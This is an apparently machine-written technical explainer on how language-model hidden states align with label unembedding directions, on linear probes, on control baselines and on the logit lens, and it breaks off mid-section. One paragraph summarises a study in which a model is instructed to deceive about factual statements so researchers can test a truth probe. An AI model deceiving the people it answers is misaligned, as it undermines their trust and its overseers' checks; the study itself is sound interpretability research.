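# Measuring how a language model's hidden states align with a label's unembedding direction

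## Hidden states, unembedding vectors and label directions

A language model classifies a text by predicting the next word. Given a film review followed by "Sentiment:", the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, and its answer is the one with the highest probability. The model makes this prediction by comparing vectors. The hidden state is a vector that holds what the model has computed from the review. Every possible next word also has a fixed vector, called its unembedding vector, and a word scores highly when this vector has a large dot product with the hidden state. Researchers use several measures to describe how well hidden states suit this comparison, many of which have "alignment" in their names. Here "alignment" refers to vectors pointing the same way, not to whether AI systems share human aims.

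Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, study how worked examples in a prompt change a model's answers. They introduce the setup with the prompt "I like this movie. Sentiment:" and the labels "positive" and "negative".

### From the prompt to a probability

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The older model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the multilingual model BLOOM has over 250,000 (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*). At each token position, the model keeps a list of $d$ numbers called the hidden state, where $d$ is often several thousand.

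A stack of layers then revises the hidden states. In the usual design, each layer adds an update to them, so $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the layer number. The update at one position can draw on the states at earlier positions but not later ones. Information about "like" and "movie" can therefore reach the final colon, whose hidden state is the only one that can reflect the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from that state.

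Before that prediction comes a normalisation step. Layer normalisation, a common version, subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Its result is the vector $h$ that meets the output layer. The output layer's weights form the unembedding matrix $W$, which has one row per vocabulary token, and the row $w_v$ that belongs to token $v$ is that token's unembedding vector. The dot product of the two vectors (multiply matching coordinates, add up the results) gives the token's score, or logit:

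$$z_v = w_v \cdot h.$$

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that are all positive and sum to one:

$$p_v = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}.$$

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so one can find the most probable class without computing probabilities (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021).

Most tokenisers treat "positive" with a leading space and "positive" without one as separate tokens, which have separate rows in the unembedding matrix. The label's row is the one for the token that would follow the colon. The analysis also assumes, as Yang and colleagues do, that each label is a single token.

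### Two labels, one direction

Write $w_+$ for the unembedding vector of "positive" and $w_-$ for that of "negative". Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels when one divides them, and what remains is

$$\log \frac{p_+}{p_-} = z_+ - z_- = (w_+ - w_-) \cdot h.$$

If the number on the right is above zero, "positive" beats "negative"; if it is below zero, "negative" wins. No other property of the hidden state bears on the choice between these two labels. Dividing $w_+ - w_-$ by its own length leaves the sign alone, and the resulting unit vector is the label-difference direction:

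$$u = \frac{w_+ - w_-}{\lVert w_+ - w_- \rVert}.$$

With only two coordinates this fits on a sheet of paper. Draw $u$ as an arrow from the centre of the sheet and a line through the centre at right angles to it. Hidden states on the arrow's side of the line get the label "positive", and those on the other side get "negative". Sliding a state parallel to the line, however far, does not change the outcome. (Some output layers also add a fixed bias to each logit. The line then moves off the centre but keeps its slope.)

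The label direction depends on the two label words rather than on the task. Using "good" and "bad" instead of "positive" and "negative" would give a different direction for the same reviews. The comparison also doesn't show how either label scores against the rest of the vocabulary. "Positive" can score much higher than "negative" while a third token, perhaps a line break, scores higher than both.

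### Why a single label vector is a different target

Cosine similarity measures how closely the hidden state points towards $w_+$ itself, without the subtraction. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. In principle, it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

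The model's probabilities do not uniquely determine $w_+$. Subtracting the same vector $a$ from every row of the unembedding matrix lowers every logit by $a \cdot h$. This scales the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. The difference $w_+ - w_-$ does not change either, because $a$ cancels, but the cosine between $h$ and $w_+$ generally does.

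A small example has the hidden state $h = (1, 1)$ and a vocabulary of just the two labels.

| Subtracted from both rows | $w_+$ | $w_-$ | Logits | Cosine of $h$ with $w_+$ | Cosine of $h$ with $u$ | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | 3 and 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 and −1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| (3, 0) | (−2, 2) | (−4, 2) | 0 and −2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

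All three rows describe the same predictor, but the cosine with $w_+$ makes the hidden state look nearly aligned with "positive" in one row and orthogonal to it in another.

This invariance is exact for any output layer that feeds linear logits into softmax. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) state the identity in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* and conclude that the component shared by all rows can't be identified from the probabilities. They also checked the identity on real models by shifting the rows by multiples of their mean. The shifted and original distributions agreed to within about $10^{-9}$ in KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are the same. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves the converse, that two sets of logits giving the same probabilities for a context can differ only by one constant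 added to all of them, so the probabilities determine only the differences between logits.

The component that unembedding vectors share is probably large enough to matter in trained models. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) reviews earlier findings that unembedding vectors are typically centred away from the origin, and that the final hidden state tends to point partly in the direction of that offset. A hidden state can then have a sizeable cosine with the unembedding vector for "positive" because it has a sizeable cosine with nearly every token's vector, including the one for "negative". In the paper's training runs that were prone to runaway logits, subtracting the mean unembedding vector cut the largest cosine between the hidden state and any unembedding vector to a small fraction of its former value. The algebra applies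 to models of any size, but those models had at most 221 million parameters, so the results don't establish how large the effect is in much larger ones.

Models that apply a nonlinear function to the logits before softmax are an exception. Gemma 2, a Google model, replaces each logit $z$ with $c \tanh(z/c)$, with $c = 30$ by default, which shrinks large logits more than small ones. Logits of 2 and 0 stay about 2 apart, while logits of 30 and 28 end up only about 0.9 apart. Adding the same constant to every logit before capping therefore changes the probabilities in such a model, as Kadav and colleagues note for tanh capping in general. But tanh preserves the order of the logits, so the sign of $(w_+ - w_-) \cdot h$ still determines which label wins.

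### Prompts with and without worked examples

A zero-shot prompt contains the query without any solved examples, as in "I like this movie. Sentiment:". In-context learning puts solved examples, called demonstrations, before the query, such as "The plot never moves. Sentiment: negative" and "A joy from start to finish. Sentiment: positive". This often improves the model's answers without any change to its weights. Yang and colleagues use eight demonstrations by default.

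The unembedding matrix is the same whether the prompt contains eight demonstrations or none, so the rows for "positive" and "negative" and the label-difference direction are the same too. The demonstrations can therefore change accuracy only by moving the hidden state at the last colon. Since only one side of the dot product varies, comparing the two kinds of prompt is a convenient way to test geometric measures.

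### Describing a cloud of hidden states

A single hidden state lies on one side of the line or the other. Studying how a model handles a task requires running many reviews through it and collecting the hidden states, each paired with its review's true label.

The simplest summary of the cloud is a pair of class means, one for the states of the positive reviews and one for the states of the negative reviews. On the sheet, an arrow from one mean to the other shows how the classes differ on average, but not whether they overlap.

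The variance of a set of points along a direction measures how spread out they are in that direction. It is the average squared distance of the points' projections from their mean, where each point is projected at right angles onto a line in that direction. The variances along any full set of perpendicular directions add up to the same total, so the variance along one direction, such as the label-difference direction, can be expressed as a share of that total.

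The singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the cloud spreads most. Subtract the overall mean from every state, stack the $n$ centred states as the rows of a matrix $\bar H$, and factor it as

$$\bar H = U \Sigma V^\top.$$

The columns of $V$ are the right singular vectors, which are perpendicular and have unit length. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and the variance along the $i$-th singular vector is $\sigma_i^2 / n$. If a two-dimensional cloud of points is shaped like an ellipse, the first singular vector runs along its long axis and the second along its short axis. The sign of each singular vector is arbitrary, so comparisons with singular vectors use the absolute value of the cosine.

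These tools do not all need the same assumptions. A difference between class means requires only averaging and subtraction. Ranking directions by variance also requires a fixed notion of length and angle in the hidden space, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Every cosine requires this too.

### What a hidden state contains and what the output layer can use

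Suppose the label-difference vector points east, and the positive states form a tight cluster in the north while the negative states form one in the south. The hidden states contain the answer, since a line running east-west would separate the classes without error. But the model's output layer uses only their position along the east-west axis to choose between the labels, and the two clusters look alike along that axis, so the model's answers are no better than guesses.

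In another example, the two clusters are centred on the east–west axis, one unit either side of the origin. Within each class, the standard deviation is 0.3 from east to west and 5 from north to south. The output layer classifies nearly every review correctly, but the label-difference direction accounts for only about 4 per cent of the total variance, and the first singular vector points due north, at right angles to it. Most of the variation is related to something other than sentiment, perhaps the review's length or subject.

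Real hidden states can vary most along a direction that has no connection with the label. Belrose and colleagues describe a small number of "rogue dimensions" with very high variance in transformer hidden states. In Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, two such dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from that layer onward.

A hidden state may contain the answer, the output layer may be able to recover the answer from it, and the answer may account for most of the variation among hidden states. Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for another. For example, predicting what the model will output from the variance of its hidden states requires a further argument or measurement.

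Probe accuracy, which Yang and colleagues report as a separability score, is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the hidden states, and it helps show whether the states contain the answer. Output alignment, or logit-lens accuracy, is the accuracy obtained by applying the model's own unembedding matrix to the states of any layer, including early ones. Four other measures concern the label-difference direction. Singular alignment compares this direction with the top singular vectors. Variance-based alignment is the share of the variance that lies along it. Mean-based alignment is the gap between the class means along it, relative to the spread within the classes. Composite alignment is the product of the variance-based and mean-based figures. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions that carry substantial variance, and it doesn't use the labels.

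## Probe accuracy and the limit it sets

A linear output layer chooses between two labels according to which side of a flat boundary the hidden state lies on. If no flat boundary can perfectly separate the hidden states of positive reviews from those of negative ones, the model must misclassify some reviews. Yang and colleagues prove that the best accuracy any such boundary can achieve is a ceiling on the model's accuracy, and they estimate this ceiling with a linear probe. The theorem holds, but on samples as small as theirs the ceiling is almost certainly 100 per cent, so the probe's accuracy must measure something other than this ceiling.

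### Separability along a direction

Take $n$ reviews with hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$, and let $q$ be any unit vector. Put a boundary through the origin at right angles to $q$, and label every state on $q$'s side "positive" and every state on the other side "negative". The separability along $q$ is the fraction of states that this rule labels correctly:

$$S(q) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i \text{ positive}} \mathbb{1}[q \cdot h_i \ge 0] + \sum_{i \text{ negative}} \mathbb{1}[q \cdot h_i < 0]\right).$$

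The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Yang and colleagues use $u$ for an arbitrary direction. Here $u is the label-difference direction, so $S(u)$ is the separability along that direction. If the positive states cluster in the north and the negative states in the south, $S$ is 1 for the direction north, 0 for south and about one half for east.

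The maximum separability $S^*$ is the largest value of $S(q)$ over all unit vectors. Some direction always reaches it, because $S(q)$ is the number of correct labels divided by $n$ and so has at most $n+1$ possible values. $S^*$ can't fall below one half, because reversing a direction that gets fewer than half the labels right turns its errors into correct answers.

### Why the model cannot beat the best boundary

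Acc is the share of reviews on which the true label scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary. Theorem 1 is the inequality $\text{Acc} \le S^*$, and its proof has two steps.

Suppose the model answers a positive review correctly. Then "positive" has outscored every other token, "negative" included, so $(w_+ - w_-) \cdot h$ is above zero and the state lies on $u$'s side of the boundary. A correctly answered negative review lies on the other side for the same reason. Every correct answer therefore also counts as correct in $S(u)$, which gives $\text{Acc} \le S(u)$. And $S(u)$ can't exceed $S^*$, because $u$ is one of the directions over which $S^*$ is the maximum. Together,

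$$\text{Acc} \le S(u) \le S^*.$$

The published proof has the inequality between the two-label and full-vocabulary comparisons backwards. As printed, it implies that extra competitors can only help the true label. Flipping the inequality sign fixes the proof and does not change the theorem.

The two inequalities also split the model's shortfall into two parts:

$$S^* - \text{Acc} = \big(S^* - S(u)\big) + \big(S(u) - \text{Acc}\big).$$

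The difference $S^* - S(u)$ is the accuracy the model loses because its label-difference direction is not the best one, and $S(u) - \text{Acc}$ is the accuracy it loses to tokens that are not labels. Suppose some boundary splits ten reviews perfectly, so $S^*$ is 100 per cent. The true label outscores the other label on eight of them, so $S(u)$ is 80 per cent. A line break outscores both labels on two of those eight, which reduces accuracy to 60 per cent. Of the 40 points lost, 20 come from the direction and 20 from the line break. The line break also outscores both labels on one of the remaining two reviews, but this doesn't reduce accuracy further because the model already had that review wrong.

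According to Yang and colleagues, accuracy equals $S^*$ if one of the two labels outscores all other tokens on every query and $u$ coincides with the best separating direction. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. An outside token doesn't lower accuracy when it wins on a query where the wrong label would have won anyway, as the line break's third win shows. Several directions can also tie for best, and $u$ only has to be one of them. Accuracy equals $S^*$ exactly when $S(u) = S^*$ and no outside token wins on a query where the true label beats the other label.

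### A thousand reviews in two thousand dimensions

Yang and colleagues evaluate accuracy on at most 1,000 queries per dataset. Gemma-2B, the smallest of their seven models, has hidden states with 2,048 coordinates. When there are fewer states than coordinates, a linear boundary can separate the labels perfectly for almost any data.

For example, suppose that in two dimensions the state $h_1 = (1,1)$ is labeled positive and $h_2 = (2,1)$ negative. The vector $(-2, 3)$ separates them, because its dot product is 1 with $h_1$ and −1 with $h_2$. If the labels are swapped, $(2, -3)$ separates them. If both labels are positive, $(0, 1)$ works, since its dot product with each state is 1. Each vector solves two linear equations in two unknowns, with the labels on the right-hand side, and these equations have a solution for any choice of labels.

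In general, stack the $n$ states as the rows of a matrix $H$ and collect the labels in a vector $t$ of entries +1 and −1. If the states are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then

$$w = H^\top (H H^\top)^{-1} t$$

satisfies $Hw = t$. Every positive state has dot product 1 with $w$ and every negative state −1, so $S^* = 1$. Nothing in the argument depends on the labels being meaningful. Labels from a coin toss would also give $S^* = 1$. Exact dependence among the states of different prompts would take a coincidence, such as a repeated prompt, and computing the rank of $H$ settles the matter for any given sample. On such a sample Theorem 1 reduces to the statement that accuracy is at most 100 per cent.

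The best direction is far from unique as well. With 1,000 independent states in 2,048 dimensions, there is a 1,048-dimensional space of vectors at right angles to every state. Adding any of them to $w$ leaves all the dot products as they were. If $v$ is a unit vector from that space and $c$ is a number, both $w + cv$ and $w - cv$ split the sample perfectly, and the cosine between them is

$$\frac{\lVert w \rVert^2 - c^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2 + c^2}.$$

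This is zero when $c = \lVert w \rVert$, and it approaches −1 as $c$ grows. Two perfect separators can therefore be at right angles or point in nearly opposite directions. Yang and colleagues define directional alignment as agreement between the label-difference direction and the direction of maximum separability, but they use substitutes for the direction of maximum separability because they consider it intractable to find. Finding a best direction can be hard when no perfect one exists. On samples of this size, though, the problem is choosing among many perfect directions, since solving a set of linear equations is enough to find one.

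Somewhat larger samples would not help. Cover's theorem (1965) counts the ways a flat boundary can label a set of points. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) explains that a boundary in $d$ dimensions can produce almost any labelling of up to about $2d$ points, and that the share it can produce drops sharply beyond that. For Gemma-2B, the drop comes at about 4,100 queries.

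A fit on the sample is more informative when the probe uses fewer dimensions. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) applies this reasoning to a probe for questions marked "must halt" in an experimental recurrent model. The probe's last step is a linear classifier on ten numbers, which with an intercept can produce every labelling of at most 11 points. There were 48 such questions, so the classifier could not have fit every possible labelling of them. It could still have fit this one by luck, and an earlier trained layer had chosen the ten numbers. A leave-one-out test gives stronger evidence. The probe was right on 29 of the 48 questions (60 per cent) when each was left out of training, compared with 37 per cent for a guesser with the same overall rate of "halt" predictions.

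### What held-out accuracy estimates

The proof of Theorem 1 also works for the whole population of reviews from which the sample came, with probabilities in place of fractions. The population's $S^*$ is usually below 1, because labels in a large population are not arbitrary and classes overlap. This is the useful ceiling, but a thousand reviews are not enough to determine it. One can instead choose a direction using some reviews and test it on others. With coin-toss labels, this test gives an accuracy of about 50 per cent, as it should.

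A direction's accuracy on new reviews is an unbiased estimate of its separability in the population, and no direction's separability exceeds the ceiling $S^*$. Apart from sampling error, the accuracy of a probe with its boundary through the origin is therefore a lower bound on $S^*$. A model can be more accurate than a probe trained on its hidden states without contradicting the theorem, because the probe may have had too little data to find a good direction.

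Standard probes also differ from $S(q)$ in having an intercept, a constant that moves the boundary off the origin. Suppose all the positive states are at 3 on a line and all the negative states are at 1. A boundary at the origin puts every state on the same side and gets half of them right, while a boundary at 2 gets them all right. An intercept matters less in more dimensions, because any large component that all the states share can serve as one. For example, if every state also has a second coordinate equal to 1, the states are $(3,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the direction $(1,-2)$ separates them without an intercept.

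The output layer has a fixed direction and, without bias terms, a fixed threshold of zero. If a model predicts "positive" for every review, its hidden states could still form two well-separated clusters along $u$, both on the positive side. A probe with an intercept would then score 100 per cent, while the model would score 50 per cent.

### Three or more labels

For $m$ labels, Yang and colleagues take the labels two at a time. Let $n_j$ be the number of queries with label $j$, and $S^*_{jk}$ the maximum separability among the queries labelled $j$ or $k$. Theorem 2 is

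$$\text{Acc} \le \frac{1}{n(m-1)} \sum_{j<k} (n_j + n_k)\, S^*_{jk}.$$

To prove this, we start from the fact that a query is classified correctly only if its true label outranks all $m-1$ other labels. We instead score each query by the fraction of other labels that the true label outranks, which is never lower than scoring it 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. We then group the comparisons by pair of labels. For each pair, the true label ranks higher for exactly the states that a single direction classifies correctly, and there are at most $(n_j + n_k) S^*_{jk}$ of these. With two labels, the formula reduces to Theorem 1.

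The pairwise average can be much higher than the accuracy. TREC, one of the datasets, has questions of six types. A model that always ranked the true type second would have an accuracy of zero, but its pairwise average would be 80 per cent, because it would rank the true type above four of the other five on every question.

The equality condition in Theorem 2 applies the one in Theorem 1 to each pair of labels. For every query whose true label is in the pair, one of the two labels must outscore all other tokens, and the difference between the labels must be the best direction for that pair. SNLI, a dataset on whether one sentence follows from another, has the labels "true", "maybe" and "false". If a query's correct answer is "maybe", the condition requires the highest-scoring token to be in both the pair "maybe" and "true" and the pair "maybe" and "false". Only "maybe" is in both, so the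 model must answer correctly. The same reasoning applies to every query when there are at least three labels, so the condition can then hold only for a model with 100 per cent accuracy.

Equality is possible below 100 per cent, but only if the model ranks the true label last among the labels on every query where another label beats it, a case the condition doesn't describe. Yang and colleagues conclude that the multiclass problem is "geometrically equivalent" to a series of two-label problems, but they prove only an upper bound. For datasets with more than two labels, they average a measure over label pairs, which gives a reasonable summary of the geometry but doesn't recover the accuracy. A plain average over pairs also differs from the sum in the theorem, which gives more weight to pairs with more queries.

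### The separability score

The separability score is the held-out accuracy of a logistic regression. This classifier gives a state $h$ the probability $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ of being positive, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the vector $w$ contains the weights and $b$ is the intercept. A common way to choose the weights is to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid h_i) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

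the form used for last-token hidden states in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026). The first term rewards a high probability for the true labels, and the second penalises large weights.

Yang and colleagues train the probe on half of the hidden states and report its accuracy on the other half. They use the default settings of scikit-learn, a Python library, which include an intercept and a penalty on squared weights, and they allow at most 100 iterations. When there are more than two labels, they train a classifier for each pair of labels and average the results.

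The training half has at most 500 states, so a perfect fit to it is as uninformative as $S^* = 1$ on the full sample. Since so many boundaries fit perfectly, the penalty largely determines which one the probe learns. The grammaticality study tunes the penalty on separate data, a step not included in the default settings.

At a true accuracy of 90 per cent, a test half of 500 reviews gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Some scores are based on far fewer examples. Yang and colleagues also made a dataset of famous people from six professions and used 90 names for testing. If the professions are evenly represented, each pair of professions has 30 of these names, 15 for training the probe and 15 for testing it, and the standard error for each pair at 90 per cent accuracy is about 8 points.

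High dimension makes it easy for a probe to memorise the training half, but memorising alone can't produce high accuracy on new data. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) trained probes to tell prompts with positive emotions from prompts with negative ones, and found clearly higher test accuracy in models with more than about 2,000 hidden dimensions. These wider models probably represent emotion more linearly, but they also differ from the narrower ones in other ways, such as overall scale, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

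### Control tasks

A probe's high accuracy on held-out data shows that the hidden states contain information that predicts the label, but not what that information is. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy might come from memorising individual words. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept that tag in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can solve the task only by identifying each word and recalling its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

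| Hidden states | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1 | linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| ELMo layer 1 | network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 1 | network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
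| untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The nonlinear network scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the control. Probes on ELMo's second layer are slightly less accurate than those on its first and barely more accurate than those on an untrained network. With the standard linear probe, the second layer has the highest selectivity of the three, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the other two rely more on word identity.

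Control tasks do not transfer directly to whole prompts. Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), notes that they suit properties of words and that their extension to sentences is unclear. A simple substitute is to shuffle the labels among the examples, as *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did in a study of geographical knowledge, averaging the results of ten shuffles. But Hewitt and Liang's control accuracies are high because the same words recur in the training and test data. If each prompt is unique, learning the shuffled training labels does not help a probe predict the test labels, and even a very flexible probe will score near chance. The comparison is then mostly useful for detecting mistakes such as duplicate prompts, and provides little information about the probe's capacity.

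A better control needs some feature that recurs across examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched in elsewhere. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Against the shuffled control, all 50 probes at the main layers had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. For film reviews, a similar control could give all reviews of the same film one random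 label.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks that hidden states can't contain random labels. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5 per cent on the random-tag task, which would have made it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other results pointed the opposite way. The objection is sound, because a state that identifies the word also determines any fixed function of the word, including a random one. A probe can also be selective and still depend on a surface feature that the control task leaves out, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

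### Baselines from untrained models and from the text

An untrained network provides another comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. The paper passes 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights, averages the hidden states over each sentence, and trains a probe for sentiment. The probe does better than chance because even random weights give "awful" and "delightful" different vectors, and a trained probe can pick up the difference. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and treating only the amount by which the original's result exceeds the copy's as a finding about training. For probes, it reports that this removes some false discoveries and substantially shrinks the remaining effects.

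A classifier that uses only the prompt's text takes even less compute. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) builds one as a baseline for a probe that detects unsafe prompts. It turns each prompt into a list of word frequencies, giving rare words more weight, and fits a logistic regression on the same data splits as the probe. The paper repeats this with word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone, then compares the probe with the best of these classifiers, the one that uses character sequences. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires the hidden-state probe to beat such a baseline by at least 10 percentage points on one of its tasks.

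The choice of test prompts matters as much as the baseline. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict, on three scales, which capabilities a query calls for, and tested them on 220 queries with deceptive wording. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three scales right for 60 per cent of these queries. Three text-based classifiers, one of which used sentence embeddings from another trained model, were right for 36 to 39 per cent, a gap that word choice alone can't explain.

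Other probes become much less accurate when the data change. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for malicious prompts on Gemma-3-4b-it scored 98.8 per cent on held-out prompts from its own dataset and 7.5 per cent on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. The separability score can't reveal this kind of failure because it uses two halves of the same dataset.

A probe may also add little to what researchers can learn from the model's output. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe on hidden states to predict whether a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics questions. The probe beat a word-frequency classifier by 0.11 AUROC. It beat a baseline fitted to the entropy of the model's output, which measures the model's uncertainty, by only 0.033, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The data, which cover 135 families of questions, therefore don't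 show that the probe is better than the entropy baseline.

### How powerful a probe should be

Researchers disagree about probe capacity because they want probes for different purposes. In Belinkov's account, Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most complex probe available, since it gives the best estimate of how much information the hidden states contain. Voita and Titov prefer to measure the effort needed to extract that information, using the length of the code needed to transmit the labels given the states. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) repeats the concern that a larger probe may learn the task itself, and adds that larger probes need more training data.

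A linear probe is the natural choice for hidden states that feed into a linear output layer. Theorem 1 concerns flat decision boundaries, and a nonlinear probe could reach an accuracy that no unembedding matrix could.

A low score doesn't show that information is missing from the hidden states. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear network in place of the usual output layer. The network reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20 per cent. In other training runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. An ordinary language model must have its answer in linear form by the final layer, but its middle layers feed further nonlinear layers and don't have to represent the answer linearly.

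### Decodable information and used information

A probe can find information in a model's hidden states that the model doesn't use. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of probing and reviews mixed evidence on whether models use what probes find. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for the grammatical number of verbs to adjust a model's hidden states, and the model improved on sentences that test agreement. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes and removed the directions they found. They saw that properties with high probe accuracy did not necessarily matter much to the model's predictions. Belinkov concludes that probes are better suited to relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another, than to absolute ones.

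Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a finer-grained test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a probe for the truth of factual statements. They instructed the model to deceive when answering "True" or "False". They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of active features out of thousands, and ranked the features once by alignment with the probe's weights and once by influence on the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". The top 200 features in the two rankings had 22 in common.

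Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. The gap between 27 and 6 per cent is inflated, partly because the shared features were selected for their influence on the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, removing the shared features flipped 12 per cent of answers and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5 per cent. The small effect of the features most aligned with the probe is more informative than this gap, but it comes from one model and one main task.

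*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) has the advantage of using a task whose correct procedure is known. Small transformers learned to process nested brackets, which requires tracking the most recent bracket still open. Probes could decode that bracket, the nesting depth, and the distance between brackets. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the most recent open bracket destroyed it.

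Hidden states can also affect a model's output when probes decode little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the states at the objects' positions influenced the predicted count, although probes could decode the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, probes decoded the count well from the same positions, but changing those states no longer affected the answer.

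At the last token's final hidden state, we can tell more directly whether the model uses what a probe finds, because nothing orthogonal to $u$ can affect the choice between two labels. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a case with about 50 possible answers, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right answer in 74 per cent of the trials that the model had answered wrongly.

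## Reading a hidden state through the unembedding layer

The logit lens compares a hidden state with the directions in the model's unembedding matrix. These are the only directions the model can use, whereas a probe can use any direction that separates the classes. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to a state from an earlier layer and gives the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. It needs no training, and at the last layer it reproduces the model's actual output.

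### The logit lens step by step

Suppose a model has 48 layers and the prompt is "I like this movie. Sentiment:". To apply the logit lens at layer 24, run the prompt through the first 24 layers and take the hidden state $h_{24}$ at the colon. Put it through the model's final normalisation, multiply the result by the unembedding matrix and read off one logit per token:

$$z = W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{24}).$$

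In a normal forward pass, the model adds an update to the hidden state at each remaining layer, up to layer 48, and then normalises the sum. Belrose and colleagues describe the logit lens as setting those updates to zero.

Leaving out the normalisation can change which label has the higher logit. Many recent models use RMS normalisation, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes as $N(h) = \Gamma h / r(h)$. Here $r(h)$ is the root-mean-square size of the coordinates, and the diagonal matrix $\Gamma$ holds a learned gain for each one. Dividing by $r(h)$ rescales all the logits equally and keeps their order, but the gains can change it. If $w_+ - w_- = (2,-1)$ and $h = (1,3)$, their dot product is −1, so "negative" has the higher logit. With gains of 2 and 1, the state becomes $(2,3)$ before the division and the dot product is 1, so "positive" has the higher logit.

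A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post about GPT-2. The early layers produced either nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, and the guesses then converged on the final prediction, often long before the last layer. After "model with 175", for example, the top token was "million" for a while before the model settled on a comma. (The real text continued with "billion".)

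Nostalgebraist points out that a model could rotate its hidden states at every layer and still perform the same computation, in which case applying the unembedding matrix to the middle layers would give meaningless results. He suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the previous state instead of replacing it, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Nostalgebraist considers this explanation incomplete because it doesn't predict how abruptly the readout stops resembling the input token after the first layer.

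### Output alignment

Yang and colleagues define output alignment as the classification accuracy of this readout. For $n$ queries with true labels $y_i$ and layer-$\ell$ states $h_{i,\ell}$, it is

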